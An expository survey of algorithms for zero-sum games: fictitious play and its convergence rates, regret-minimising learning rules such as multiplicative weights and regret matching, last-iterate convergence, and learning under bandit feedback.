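Replacing each number p with a payoff of (−n)^p to Alice turns a parity game with n points into a mean-payoff game. On any cycle, the payoff for the largest number outweighs the payoffs for all the smaller ones combined, so the average is positive exactly when the largest number is even. But the payoffs can have very many digits, and the older algorithms for mean-payoff games were fast only when the payoffs were small.

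The complexity of these games was a puzzle for decades. As *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time* explains, once one player's positional strategy is fixed, a program can check in polynomial time whether the other player can still win. So whichever player wins, a winning strategy is a short proof of it. Few natural problems have short proofs for both answers but no known polynomial-time algorithm.

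Knowing the values of a mean-payoff game doesn't make its optimal strategies easy to find. Dorfman and Zwick proved that an algorithm for finding one player's optimal strategy, given the other's, could solve the whole game with only polynomially more work. A best response to the known strategy may not be optimal. Suppose the minimiser owns point A and the maximiser owns point B. Staying at either point gives a payoff of 0, and going from A to B and back gives a total of −1. The value is 0. If the minimiser always stays at A, moving from B to A is a best response for the maximiser. But it isn't optimal, because a minimiser who returned to B every time would bring the average down to −1/2.

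In practice, programs solve these games quickly by strategy iteration, which repeatedly improves one player's positional strategy against the other's best response. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) helps explain this speed by showing that a version of the method takes polynomial time on average after small random changes to the costs. Hard cases are therefore rare, and slightly changing their costs usually makes them easy.

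Worst-case guarantees improved in stages. In 2017, Cristian Calude and four colleagues found a quasipolynomial algorithm for parity games. Its running time is roughly n raised to a power of log n, where n is the input size, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Their technique didn't extend to mean-payoff games.

OpenAI closed that gap in October 2026, when it released 722 mathematical manuscripts. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, called the release a "treasure trove". One manuscript gives a deterministic quasipolynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games, and others extend the result to games with chance moves and to games that combine mean-payoff and parity objectives. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), part of the release comes with computer-checkable proofs.

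In the same month, Soleymani and Farina (2026) reached similar bounds with a different method in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. Their algorithm finds the fixed point of any contraction in which distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, as in Shapley's argument. Repeating Shapley's step can take exponentially long when the chance of stopping is tiny, because each repetition removes very little of the error. The new algorithm instead keeps a box that contains the fixed point and trims an eighth off its width in every coordinate each round. To decide which side it can safely trim, it solves problems with half as many coordinates and combines the resulting hints by weighted voting. With d coordinates, a shrinkage of γ per step and an error of at most ε, the number of operations is at most log(1/(γε)) raised to the power of a constant times (log d)². The algorithm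 solves simple stochastic games exactly, and mean-payoff and parity games through known conversions.

By 28 November, Kalai was reporting a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information, which improved on the earlier quasipolynomial bounds. This class includes simple stochastic games, and known conversions extend the result to mean-payoff and parity games. Shapley's games fall outside the class because the players move simultaneously, but Soleymani and Farina's algorithm approximates the games' discounted values in quasipolynomial time.

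## Fictitious play and how slowly it converges

Linear programming finds both players' minimax strategies at once, from the whole payoff matrix. Players who meet repeatedly could instead learn from what the opponent has done. George Brown of the RAND Corporation proposed one way to do this, fictitious play, in 1949 and published it in 1951. In each round, each player chooses a best response to how often the opponent has used each pure strategy so far. Roughgarden's *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) interprets this as each player assuming that the opponent uses the same mixed strategy in every round. The assumption is false because both players keep adjusting, but in zero-sum games their frequencies still approach minimax strategies.

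Brown intended fictitious play as a way to compute solutions. Luce and Raiffa thought it also made equilibrium more believable, because players could reach equilibrium through experience alone, even in a game too complicated for them to analyse. In *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), Daskalakis and Pan quote this view and question it because the process can be extremely slow.

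### The first rounds of the running game

Suppose the players of the running game start with Top and Left, and choose the option listed first whenever two are equally good. The table shows their choices, their frequencies so far and the duality gap, which is the sum of their exploitabilities:

| Round | Row player | Column player | Frequency of Top | Frequency of Left | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
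| 1 | Top | Left | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Top | Right | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Top | Right | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Bottom | Right | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Bottom | Left | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 6 | Top | Left | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | Top | Left | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 8 | Top | Left | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 9 | Top | Left | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | Top | Left | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
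| 100 | Top | Right | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | Top | Left | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.046 |

The minimax frequencies are 0.8 for Top and 0.4 for Left. The column player's frequency of Left is exactly 0.4 after round 5, and the row player's frequency of Top is exactly 0.8 after round 10. Neither player stays there, because each is responding to an opponent whose frequencies are still wrong.

The gap is easier to follow when multiplied by the number of rounds. After 1,000 rounds, always playing Top would have earned the row player 422 against the column player's past choices, and no other row would have earned more. Always playing Left would have conceded 376 against the row player's past choices, and no other column would have conceded less. The multiplied gap is therefore 422 − 376 = 46.

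This total never falls. In each round the players choose the leading row and the leading column, and the entry where that row and column meet is added to both their scores, so the difference between the scores does not change. The total can rise only when another row or column takes the lead. The gap therefore shrinks only because the number of rounds grows faster than the total.

In the running game, play cycles through the four cells in a fixed order. Starting from round 12, the first four cycles take 30, 55, 80 and 105 rounds, and each adds between 4 and 6 to the total. The cycles get longer because options fall further behind as the total grows, so they take longer to catch up. After s cycles, the total is roughly proportional to s and the number of rounds to s². So after t rounds, the total is roughly proportional to √t and the gap to 1/√t, or t^(−1/2).

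### Robinson's proof and Karlin's conjecture

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the gap approaches zero in every finite zero-sum game, whatever the first moves are and however the players break ties. Her proof uses induction on the size of the matrix and divides play into long blocks of rounds. If some row or column is never a best response during a block, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, in which the total grows slowly by the induction hypothesis.

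If instead every row and column is a best response at some point in the block, each had the best score for its player at that point. The size of the payoffs limits how far its score can fall behind the best by the end of the block, so the rows' scores end close together, as do the columns'. This keeps the total below a fixed multiple of the block's length, however long play lasted before the block. In both cases the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the gap approaches zero.

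The theorem needs the zero-sum condition. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a general-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never converges to a Nash equilibrium.

Robinson's induction implies that the gap after t rounds is at most t^(−1/(m+n−2)), up to a constant factor, for a matrix with m rows and n columns. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds for a 2-by-2 game, where it is t^(−1/2), and about 262,000 times as many for a 10-by-10 game, where it is t^(−1/18).

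Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is t^(−1/2) in every game. Simulations supported this for decades. An idealised version with continuous time also supported it. There, players can switch as soon as another option draws level, so the total doesn't rise, and Christopher Harris showed in 1998 that the gap falls as 1/t. In ordinary fictitious play, players can switch only between rounds, when the other option may already be ahead.

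Felix Brandt and colleagues found games in which exponentially many rounds pass before either player uses any action that belongs to an equilibrium. Daskalakis and Pan point out that this does not contradict Karlin's conjecture, because the gap could still shrink at the rate he expected.

### Slow play with and without ties

Daskalakis and Pan refuted the conjecture in 2014 for the case where players may break ties in any way. In their game, each player picks one of n numbers, and the row player wins 1 if the numbers match. The row player's best response is the number the column player has picked most often, and the column player's best response is the number the row player has picked least often. Ties are common because these counts are whole numbers. If the players always break ties in the most damaging way, the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/n).

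With three numbers, for example, the players can make the scores of the first two equal, then play a slow two-number game with those two while the third goes unused. They then restore the original pattern and repeat the process for longer. With a fourth number, they can repeat the slow three-number game in the same way.

This is weak evidence about how real players would do, because convergence stays slow only if the players' tie-breaking rule changes over time. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) that fictitious play in the same game converges at Karlin's rate if each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. The reason is much the same as in the running game. Play alternates between two kinds of phase, and each pair of phases adds at most a constant to the total and lasts at least as many rounds as the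 total at its start.

That left open whether Karlin's conjecture holds for play without such ties. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, showed that it does not, using a 10-by-10 game in which no ties occur after the first round and fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/3).

Nine of the ten actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors. The tenth sets the starting scores and is played only in the first round. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, two players who both start with Rock and break ties in a fixed order play Rock once, Paper three times, Scissors five times, Rock seven times, and so on. Their leading score grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so it grows fastest in the early rounds.

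Wang links the copies so that playing one of them sets back the others. Each time the players return to a copy, they resume from an earlier stage, where the leading score grows faster. The kth visit takes a number of rounds proportional to k² for large k and adds an amount proportional to k to the leading score. After k visits, the leading score is proportional to k² and the number of rounds t is proportional to k³, so the gap is proportional to 1/k, or t^(−1/3). The first visit takes only 1,362 rounds, so the game doesn't have to be extremely long for this pattern to begin.

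### Games with arbitrarily slow rates

For every whole number k ≥ 2, *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k). Both players start with the same specified action, and each then has exactly one best response in every round. Halving the gap eventually takes 16 times as many rounds with 20 actions per player, and 256 times as many with 76. So no single power of t can describe the worst case for all games.

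The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and builds larger games one level at a time. Each level keeps the previous game's payoffs and adds an "endpoint" action and two groups of "reset" actions. The players first follow the smaller game for a long stretch, and the endpoint action's score overtakes the leading score only when that stretch is over. Playing the endpoint action once makes the first reset action the best response.

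The first group of reset actions lowers the scores of all the old actions, and the second group raises them again. By the end, the smaller game's scores are higher than at an earlier stage of that game, but the differences between them are the same. Best responses depend only on these differences, so the players repeat much of the smaller game.

On the step from k = 2 to k = 3, stretch q consists of trips q to 2q − 1 round rock-paper-scissors. The next trip would be number 2q, but the reset takes the players back to trip q + 1, where trips are shorter and the leading score rises faster. The arithmetic is then the same as in Wang's game. After q stretches, the leading score is proportional to q^(k−1) and the number of rounds to q^k, because each further level raises both powers by one.

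The hard part is finding one fixed matrix that produces this behaviour for infinitely many stretches of increasing length. Abernethy and colleagues write the scores and each action's play count as polynomials in q. Matching the coefficients turns infinitely many conditions into a finite set of equations for the payoffs. Because each level contains only one copy of the previous game, the number of actions grows with the square of k. Extending Wang's method directly would use several copies at each level, and the number would grow exponentially.

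They developed the games and the proofs with ChatGPT and Gemini models from the summer of 2026, starting with a game whose rate is t^(−1/4). ChatGPT also helped them write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the proof passed this check. A team at Google obtained a similar result using another AI system.

These games are a poor guide to how long fictitious play takes in practice. The first stage of the slow pattern alone lasts about 10⁶⁷ rounds in the 20-action game and about 10³⁵¹ in the 31-action game. The payoffs in the 20-action game have numerators of up to 320 digits. Such sizes come from cautious choices in the proof and may not be necessary. Fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/3) in a separate 7-by-7 game, so convergence can be slow with fewer actions than Wang used.

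### Where the fast rate holds

Karlin's rate does hold in some classes of games. Robinson's bound gives it when each player has two actions. In 2019 Abernethy and colleagues proved it for positive diagonal matrices, assuming ties are broken in a fixed order. In these games, if both players choose the same action, the row player wins an amount that depends on that action; otherwise the row player wins nothing. In 2025 Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved the same rate for generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors, provided both players start the same way and use the same tie-breaking rule.

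Nobody has found a general description of the games in which fictitious play converges this fast. Experiments with random payoffs usually show the t^(−1/2) rate, but there is no proof that it holds for random games.

### Frequencies that never settle

Even when the gap approaches zero, a player's frequencies may never settle down. Robinson's theorem says only that they approach the set of minimax strategies, which may contain more than one. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives this example:

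| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

The value is 1/4, and the row player can guarantee it by choosing row 1 with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. While row 1's frequency is strictly inside this range, the column player's best response is column 3. That column adds the same amount to both rows' scores, so the leading row stays ahead, and the row player keeps choosing it until its frequency exceeds 3/4. The column player then switches to the column where that row earns nothing, the other row takes the lead, and the frequency moves back through the range. These crossings continue forever, and each takes about twice as many rounds as all the play before it.

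Moon proves that, under every tie-breaking rule, a player's frequencies can't converge to any single strategy if four conditions hold. First, neither player has a strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some other strategy whatever the opponent does. Second, the player's set of minimax strategies has positive measure, so it includes a strategy that remains minimax after any sufficiently small change in its probabilities. Third, every strategy in the set uses every action with positive probability. Fourth, the player's initial frequencies are outside the set, which is always true for a player who starts with no history.

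These conditions rule out the running game, where each player has only one minimax strategy. They also rule out almost every game with payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution, since such games have a single equilibrium. But the payoffs in games people construct are often whole numbers or simple fractions, which makes larger sets of minimax strategies possible. In Moon's games, a player's own frequencies never stop moving, so the player can't wait for them to settle as a sign of having learned enough.

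### Choosing the size of each step

Fictitious play is also a rule for updating a pair of mixed strategies. After t rounds, each player's updated strategy puts weight 1/(t + 1) on the next best response and the rest on the old strategy. Several variants change what the players respond to. In anticipatory fictitious play, for example, each player also takes into account the move that the opponent would make next. In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) keep the usual best responses but choose the weight that minimizes the duality gap.

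Choosing the weight greedily can leave the method stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with Rock, the best weight on Paper is 2/3, after which Paper and Scissors are equally good responses. If the tie-breaking rule selects Paper, any further step towards Paper increases the gap, so the best weight is 0 and nothing changes. Markakis and Santorinaios avoid this by requiring a tiny minimum weight, which is enough to break the tie, but the gap eventually stops falling at a level that depends on the minimum.

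In a random 50-by-50 game, their method reduced the gap to 0.0001 in about 4 seconds, while ordinary fictitious play took 195 seconds, even though each step of their method takes longer to compute. In their experiments with n actions per player, the gap after T steps was roughly proportional to n/T.

The paper's theorem gives a rate of 1/(κT), where κ depends on the game, but the proof has a problem. It needs a lower bound on how clearly the best responses stand out from the other actions, relative to the gap. The paper instead defines κ as the largest value of this ratio, and the ratio can be almost zero close to a tie. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method's speed than the theorem is. The method is also less plausible as an account of how opponents learn, because choosing the weight requires knowing both players' strategies and the payoff matrix.

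### How the rate depends on the number of actions

The worst possible convergence rate of ordinary fictitious play for a given number of actions is still unknown. If each player has n actions, Robinson's bound is t^(−1/(2n−2)). Adversarial tie-breaking can produce a rate of t^(−1/n), so the bound has roughly the right dependence on n if players may break ties in any way.

Without ties, the exponent for the slowest family of games that Abernethy and colleagues constructed shrinks in proportion to 1/√n rather than 1/n. For 76 actions, their game converges at t^(−1/8), while Robinson's bound guarantees only t^(−1/150). They leave open whether games with an exponent proportional to 1/n can exist under a fixed tie-breaking rule.

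## Learning by minimising regret

The worst-case guarantee for fictitious play weakens quickly as the number of actions grows. Learning rules that keep each player's regret low avoid this problem. With these rules, the duality gap of the players' average strategies after t rounds is at most proportional to 1/√t in every finite zero-sum game, and some of the rules do better.

### Regret and the duality gap

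A player's regret is the total that the best single action would have earned against the opponent's past play, minus the total the player earned. After 1,000 rounds of fictitious play in the running game, the best row would have earned 422 and the best column would have conceded 376. If the row player earned E, the row player's regret is 422 − E and the column player's is E − 376. E cancels when these are added, leaving 46, which is 1,000 times the duality gap.

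The same cancellation works when players use mixed strategies and measure regret in expected payoffs. Let x̄ and ȳ be the players' average strategies over T rounds, and let E be the row player's total expected payoff. Then:

- row player's regret = T × (highest payoff of any row against ȳ) − E
- column player's regret = E − T × (lowest payoff of any column against x̄)

Adding the two lines cancels E, so the two regrets sum to T times the duality gap of x̄ and ȳ. So if neither player's regret exceeds R, the average strategies have a gap of at most 2R/T. They approach equilibrium whenever both regrets grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

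Fictitious play keeps regret low only if the opponent uses it too. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the row player uses fictitious play with a known tie-breaking rule, the column player can predict each move and mismatch it. The row player then loses T over T rounds. The better of always showing heads and always showing tails would have earned at least 0, so the regret is at least T. A player has to randomise to keep regret low against every opponent.

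### Multiplicative weights

*Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) gave a simple rule of this kind, generalising an earlier prediction method by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. The player first rescales the payoffs as losses between 0 and 1 and gives every action a weight of 1. In each round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. After the round, the player multiplies each action's weight by (1 − ε) raised to the power of the loss that the action would have suffered, where ε sets how fast the player learns.

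In the running example, the row player's payoffs run from −2 to 2, so a payoff a becomes a loss of (2 − a)/4. Suppose ε is 1/2 and the column player starts with Left. Top would have lost 1/4 and Bottom 1, so their weights become 0.84 and 0.5, and the probability of Top rises from 0.5 to 0.63. If the column player then chooses Right, Top's loss is 1/2 and Bottom's is 0. The weights become 0.59 and 0.5, and the probability of Top falls to 0.54. Fictitious play would have chosen Top with probability 1 after the first round.

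The regret bound comes from following the total weight, which starts at n for n actions. If the player's expected loss in a round is L, the total weight shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − εL, which is at most e^(−εL). After T rounds, the total is therefore at most n·e^(−εS), where S is the player's total expected loss. It is also at least the weight of the best single action, (1 − ε)^B, where B is that action's total loss. Taking logarithms, and using −ln(1 − ε) ≤ ε + ε² for ε up to 1/2, gives

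S − B ≤ εB + (ln n)/ε ≤ εT + (ln n)/ε.

Choosing ε = √(ln n / T) makes the regret at most 2√(T ln n). Freund and Schapire's own bound is slightly better, at √(2T ln n) + ln n. A player who doesn't know T in advance can restart with a smaller ε each time the number of rounds doubles.

The bound holds against any opponent, even one who sees the mixed strategy before replying. The player doesn't need to know the payoff matrix, only what each action would have lost in each round. Even against a strong opponent, the player's average loss exceeds the value by no more than the regret per round. If the opponent makes mistakes, the player does nearly as well as the best fixed reply to them.

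*The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, a survey by Arora, Hazan and Kale, gives a bound on the number of rounds needed to solve a game when one player uses this rule and the other best-responds in every round. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and the player using the rule has n actions, 16 ln(n)/δ² rounds are enough to find a strategy for each player with an exploitability of at most δ. For δ = 0.01, that is about 370,000 rounds with 10 actions and 1.1 million with 1,000. Halving δ quadruples the bound for any n.

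### Another proof of the minimax theorem

The regret bound also implies that every matrix game has a value. For any pair of strategies, the highest payoff of any row against the column player's strategy is at least the min-max value, because the min-max value is the lowest the column player can make that payoff. Similarly, the lowest payoff of any column against the row player's strategy is at most the max-min value. The duality gap of any pair is therefore at least the min-max value minus the max-min value.

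If both players use multiplicative weights for T rounds, the gap of their average strategies is at most proportional to 1/√T. The difference between the minimax and maximin values is no larger than this gap and doesn't depend on T, so it must be zero. Freund and Schapire gave a version of this argument in which only one player uses the rule and the other always best-responds. Unlike the fixed-point proof, the regret argument gives a way to find optimal strategies.

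### Regret matching

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced regret matching in 2000. The player tracks a regret for each action. An action's regret is how much more the player would have earned in total by playing it in every round so far. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret, ignoring actions whose regret is negative. If no regret is positive, all actions are equally likely.

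Here are three rounds of rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1 and a loss −1. The probabilities and regrets are in the order rock, paper, scissors:

| Round | Player's probabilities | Opponent's action | Player's expected payoff | Regrets after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Rock | 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | −1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | Paper | −2/3 | 5/3, 5/3, 5/3 |

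After the first round, only paper has a positive regret, so the player is certain to choose it and loses to scissors. Rock would have won 1 instead of losing 1, which adds 2 to its regret. Scissors would have drawn, which adds 1. The player is therefore twice as likely to choose rock as paper in round 3. After round 3, the opponent has used each action once, so all three regrets are equal and the player goes back to choosing at random.

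Regret matching works because the sum of the squared positive regrets grows by at most n per round when there are n actions and payoffs run from 0 to 1. In each round, the amounts added to the regrets average to zero when weighted by the player's probabilities. Those probabilities are proportional to the positive regrets, so the cross terms cancel when the new regrets are squared and summed. The sum therefore grows by at most the sum of the squared additions, each of which is at most 1. After T rounds the sum is at most nT, so no regret exceeds √(nT).

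This bound is worse than the one for multiplicative weights when there are many actions, but in practice regret matching and its variants often solve large games faster, as Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*. One advantage of regret matching is that it has no learning rate to tune. Doubling every payoff doubles every regret and leaves the probabilities unchanged, whereas the right ε for multiplicative weights depends on the size of the payoffs.

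Regret matching⁺, a variant that Oskari Tammelin published in 2014, resets negative regrets to zero after every round. In the example, the regret for scissors would start round 2 at 0 instead of −1 and end it at 1. The player would then choose scissors with probability 1/4 in round 3, so an action that did badly early on comes back into use sooner.

### Why play circles the equilibrium

Low regret brings the players' average strategies close to equilibrium, but their current strategies may stay far from it. Suppose both players in matching pennies favour heads. The column player, who wants the coins to differ, shifts towards tails. Once the column player favours tails, the row player shifts to tails as well. The column player then moves back to heads, and the row player follows. Plotted as a point, the two players' probabilities of heads move around the equilibrium at (1/2, 1/2).

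*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies an idealised version in which the players adjust continuously. For multiplicative weights in matching pennies, the product of the four probabilities in the two strategies never changes. This product is 1/16 at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else, so players who start elsewhere never reach the equilibrium. The paper proves that play typically cycles under a broad family of low-regret rules. In games whose equilibrium uses every action, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Regret per round falls as 1/t in this version, so play can keep cycling even when regret is very low.

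A simpler rule shows why the average converges anyway. Let p and q be the amounts by which the row player's and the column player's probabilities of heads exceed 1/2. The row player's expected payoff is 4pq, so the row player gains by raising p when q is positive, and the column player gains by lowering q when p is positive. Suppose that in each round p increases by sq and q decreases by sp, where s is a small step size. Over T rounds, the values of q add up to the total change in p divided by s. Since p can't change by more than 1, the average of q is at most 1/(sT) in size. With s = 0.1, the column player's average probability of heads is within 0.01 of 1/2 after 1,000 rounds, even if the probability itself has swung widely. The calculation holds until a probability reaches 0 or 1 and can't move any further.

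With steps of a fixed size, that will eventually happen, because each round multiplies p² + q² by 1 + s² and the point spirals outwards. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that multiplicative weights also moves away from an equilibrium that uses every action. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, according to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), the players end up close to pure strategies most of the time, the opposite of equilibrium play. The averages can still be good. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* shows that regret per round vanishes for gradient steps of fixed size in games with two actions per player, such as matching pennies.

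An average strategy is enough for someone who computes it before playing, but it is less useful to players who have to learn while they play. A column player whose current probability of heads is 0.7 loses 0.4 per round to an opponent who notices, even if that probability averages exactly 1/2 over the long run.

Averages can also be hard to compute. A mixed strategy for a small game is a short list of numbers, but in a large game it may be a neural network. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that it isn't clear how to average neural networks as strategies. Averaging their weights doesn't average their behaviour, and storing every past network takes a lot of memory. Poor early strategies also continue to have some effect on the average. Researchers have therefore looked for methods with last-iterate convergence, meaning that the current strategies themselves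 approach equilibrium, not just their average.

### Looking one step ahead

The players in matching pennies circle because each responds to the opponent's current strategy, and the opponent then moves. The extragradient method corrects for this by adding a trial step. Both players work out where an ordinary step would take them, then step from their original positions using the payoffs against the opponent's trial strategy. In matching pennies, each round multiplies p² + q² by 1 − s² + s⁴, which is less than 1 for any step size s between 0 and 1, so the point spirals inwards.

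The trial step requires evaluating the payoffs twice per round. Optimistic methods avoid the second evaluation by extrapolating from the last change in payoffs. The extrapolated payoffs are twice the latest ones minus the previous ones, so the row player increases p by s(2q − q′), where q′ is the value of q one round earlier.

The table compares these methods in matching pennies when the row player starts with a 0.7 probability of heads, the column player starts at 0.5, and s is 0.1. The distance is √(p² + q²), which starts at 0.2. In the alternating version, the row player takes an ordinary step, then the column player responds to the row player's new strategy.

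| Method | Distance from equilibrium after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary steps, both at once | 0.33 |
| Ordinary steps, alternating | about 0.20 |
| Extragradient | 0.12 |
| Optimistic | 0.12 |

Alternating keeps the point on a closed ellipse, so it stops the outward spiral without creating an inward one.

The same corrections work for multiplicative weights. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the optimistic version converges to equilibrium. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, studied an extragradient version with a small real step and a trial step so large that it is nearly a best response. They proved that if the game has a single equilibrium and the real step is small enough, the duality gap shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round. They also proved that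 this method doesn't guarantee low regret, so a rule can converge when both players use it and still not protect a player against an arbitrary opponent.

Optimism also makes the average strategies converge faster. An optimistic player's regret is at most a constant, plus a multiple of the squared changes in the payoffs from round to round, minus a multiple of the squared changes in the player's own strategy. One player's payoffs change only because the other player's strategy does. With small enough steps, the amount that a player's strategy changes subtract from that player's bound outweighs the amount they add to the opponent's, so the summed regret stays below a constant however long play goes on. The duality gap of the average strategies after T rounds is then at most proportional to 1/T instead of 1/√T.

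The right step size normally depends on how large the payoffs are. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) removes the need to know this in advance by adapting the step size to the payoffs seen so far. This rule keeps each player's regret below a multiple of the payoff range times the logarithm of the number of actions.

How fast the strategies in use are guaranteed to converge depends on whether the guarantee's constants may depend on the game. A geometric rate is eventually the fastest, but its factor depends on the game and can be so close to 1 that the strategies barely improve for a long time. Fasoulakis and colleagues give 1/√t as the best rate known with constants that don't depend on the payoffs. However, Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, cite several methods that achieve 1/t. Fiegel and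 colleagues mention a 2024 proof that some standard optimistic methods can't achieve 1/t without a constant that depends on the game.

### Updating the players in turn

Programs that solve large games usually update the players' strategies alternately, because this works better in practice. Most of the theory assumed simultaneous updates. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues narrowed this gap between theory and practice with proofs for two alternating versions of regret matching⁺.

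The simpler of the two makes a small change to an existing optimistic version, predictive regret matching⁺. That method adds the latest round's changes to the regrets a second time before choosing the next strategy, as a forecast of the coming round. Nguyen and colleagues add only half as much the second time. With alternating updates, the gap of the average strategies falls as 1/T, and the smallest gap of any pair of strategies used so far falls at least as fast as 1/√T. The strategies in use converge to a single equilibrium, even if the game has many, but the paper doesn't prove how fast.

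The order of updates can determine whether play converges. Nguyen and colleagues demonstrate this with rock-paper-scissors plus a fourth action that is always worse than the others. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, players who start by choosing uniformly at random are already at equilibrium. Here, rock, paper and scissors earn 4, 3 and 3 against the fourth action, so the first update gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If both players then keep updating simultaneously, neither uses the fourth action again, but their strategies never converge, and the duality gap stays above about 0.58 in the long run. If they update alternately, they converge to choosing rock, paper and scissors equally often.

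Half is the only fixed fraction for which the paper's proof technique works in every game. Other fractions might still work, because the condition behind the proof is sufficient but not necessary. However, there is some numerical evidence against one third, which an earlier method used. In a game with 177,702 actions per player, constructed by computer search, the strategies being played were still swinging widely after a billion rounds.

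In 33 comparisons across 15 games with several moves, the halved forecast reached a given accuracy in fewer rounds than the full forecast 20 times, and in more rounds six times. The full forecast remains one of the best methods in practice, but nobody has proved that it converges in every game when players alternate.

### Learning from sampled payoffs

The methods so far need to know what every action would have earned. Often a player sees only the payoff of the action they chose, a setting known as bandit feedback, after slot machines. The usual remedy is to estimate the chosen action's loss as the observed loss divided by the probability of choosing that action, and to estimate every other action's loss as 0. If an action has probability 1/10 and a loss of 0.6, its estimated loss is 6 in a tenth of the rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.6. The estimates are right on average but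 vary widely when probabilities are small.

Average strategies can still converge at a rate of t^(−1/2), the best possible with such noisy information. The strategies in use can't. Fiegel and colleagues proved this in 2025 with a small game in which every loss is 0 or 1. The entries are the probabilities that the row player loses 1:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
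| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The row player needs the sign of ε to find the minimax strategy but knows only its size. The column player's minimax strategy is to mix evenly. The row player then loses half the time in either row, whatever ε is, and so learns nothing about the sign. If the column player's probabilities are δ away from even, each round in row 1 provides evidence proportional to (δε)², so the row player learns less the closer the column player is to mixing evenly.

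Because of this trade-off, the best possible rates for the strategies in use are t^(−1/3) in expectation and t^(−1/4) with high probability. If δ has to shrink as t^(−1/4) in every round, the values of δ² add up to roughly √t, which is enough to detect an ε of about t^(−1/4) but no smaller. If the gap only has to be small on average, the column player can use a very uneven mixture in a fraction t^(−1/3) of the rounds. This gives the row player about t^(2/3) informative rounds and lowers the detectable ε to about t^(−1/3).

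Methods took some years to reach these limits. The first guarantee, from 2023, was t^(−1/8) with high probability, and a later one was t^(−1/5). *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, April 2026) gave the first method that achieves t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, in every round with high probability and without communication between the players. The method keeps the payoff estimates under control by adding a penalty that rises steeply as any probability approaches zero. The penalty is gradually weakened as play goes on.

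Seeing the opponent's actions removes most of the difficulty. The row player in the example could then record the losses against each column separately and estimate ε even while the column player mixed evenly. Companies can often see a competitor's prices, and a defender can see which target an attacker chose. Hait and colleagues showed that the strategies in use can then converge at t^(−1/2) with high probability. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the rates compare as follows:

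| What each player sees | Rate for the strategies in use | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Own sampled payoff, guarantee with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 100 million |
| Own sampled payoff, guarantee in expectation | t^(−1/3) | 1 million |
| Own sampled payoff and the opponent's action | t^(−1/2) | 10,000 |

The problem is still harder than finding the best of several slot machines, where trying a good machine also shows how good it is. To judge a pair of strategies in a game, the players must know what each could gain by deviating, and finding out may mean playing pairs far from equilibrium. Hait and colleagues therefore never rule out an action completely. Their method estimates the whole payoff matrix and solves a penalised version of the estimated game, updating the strategies only about log t times in t rounds. In experiments on security games, it converged faster than methods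 that ignored the opponent's actions.

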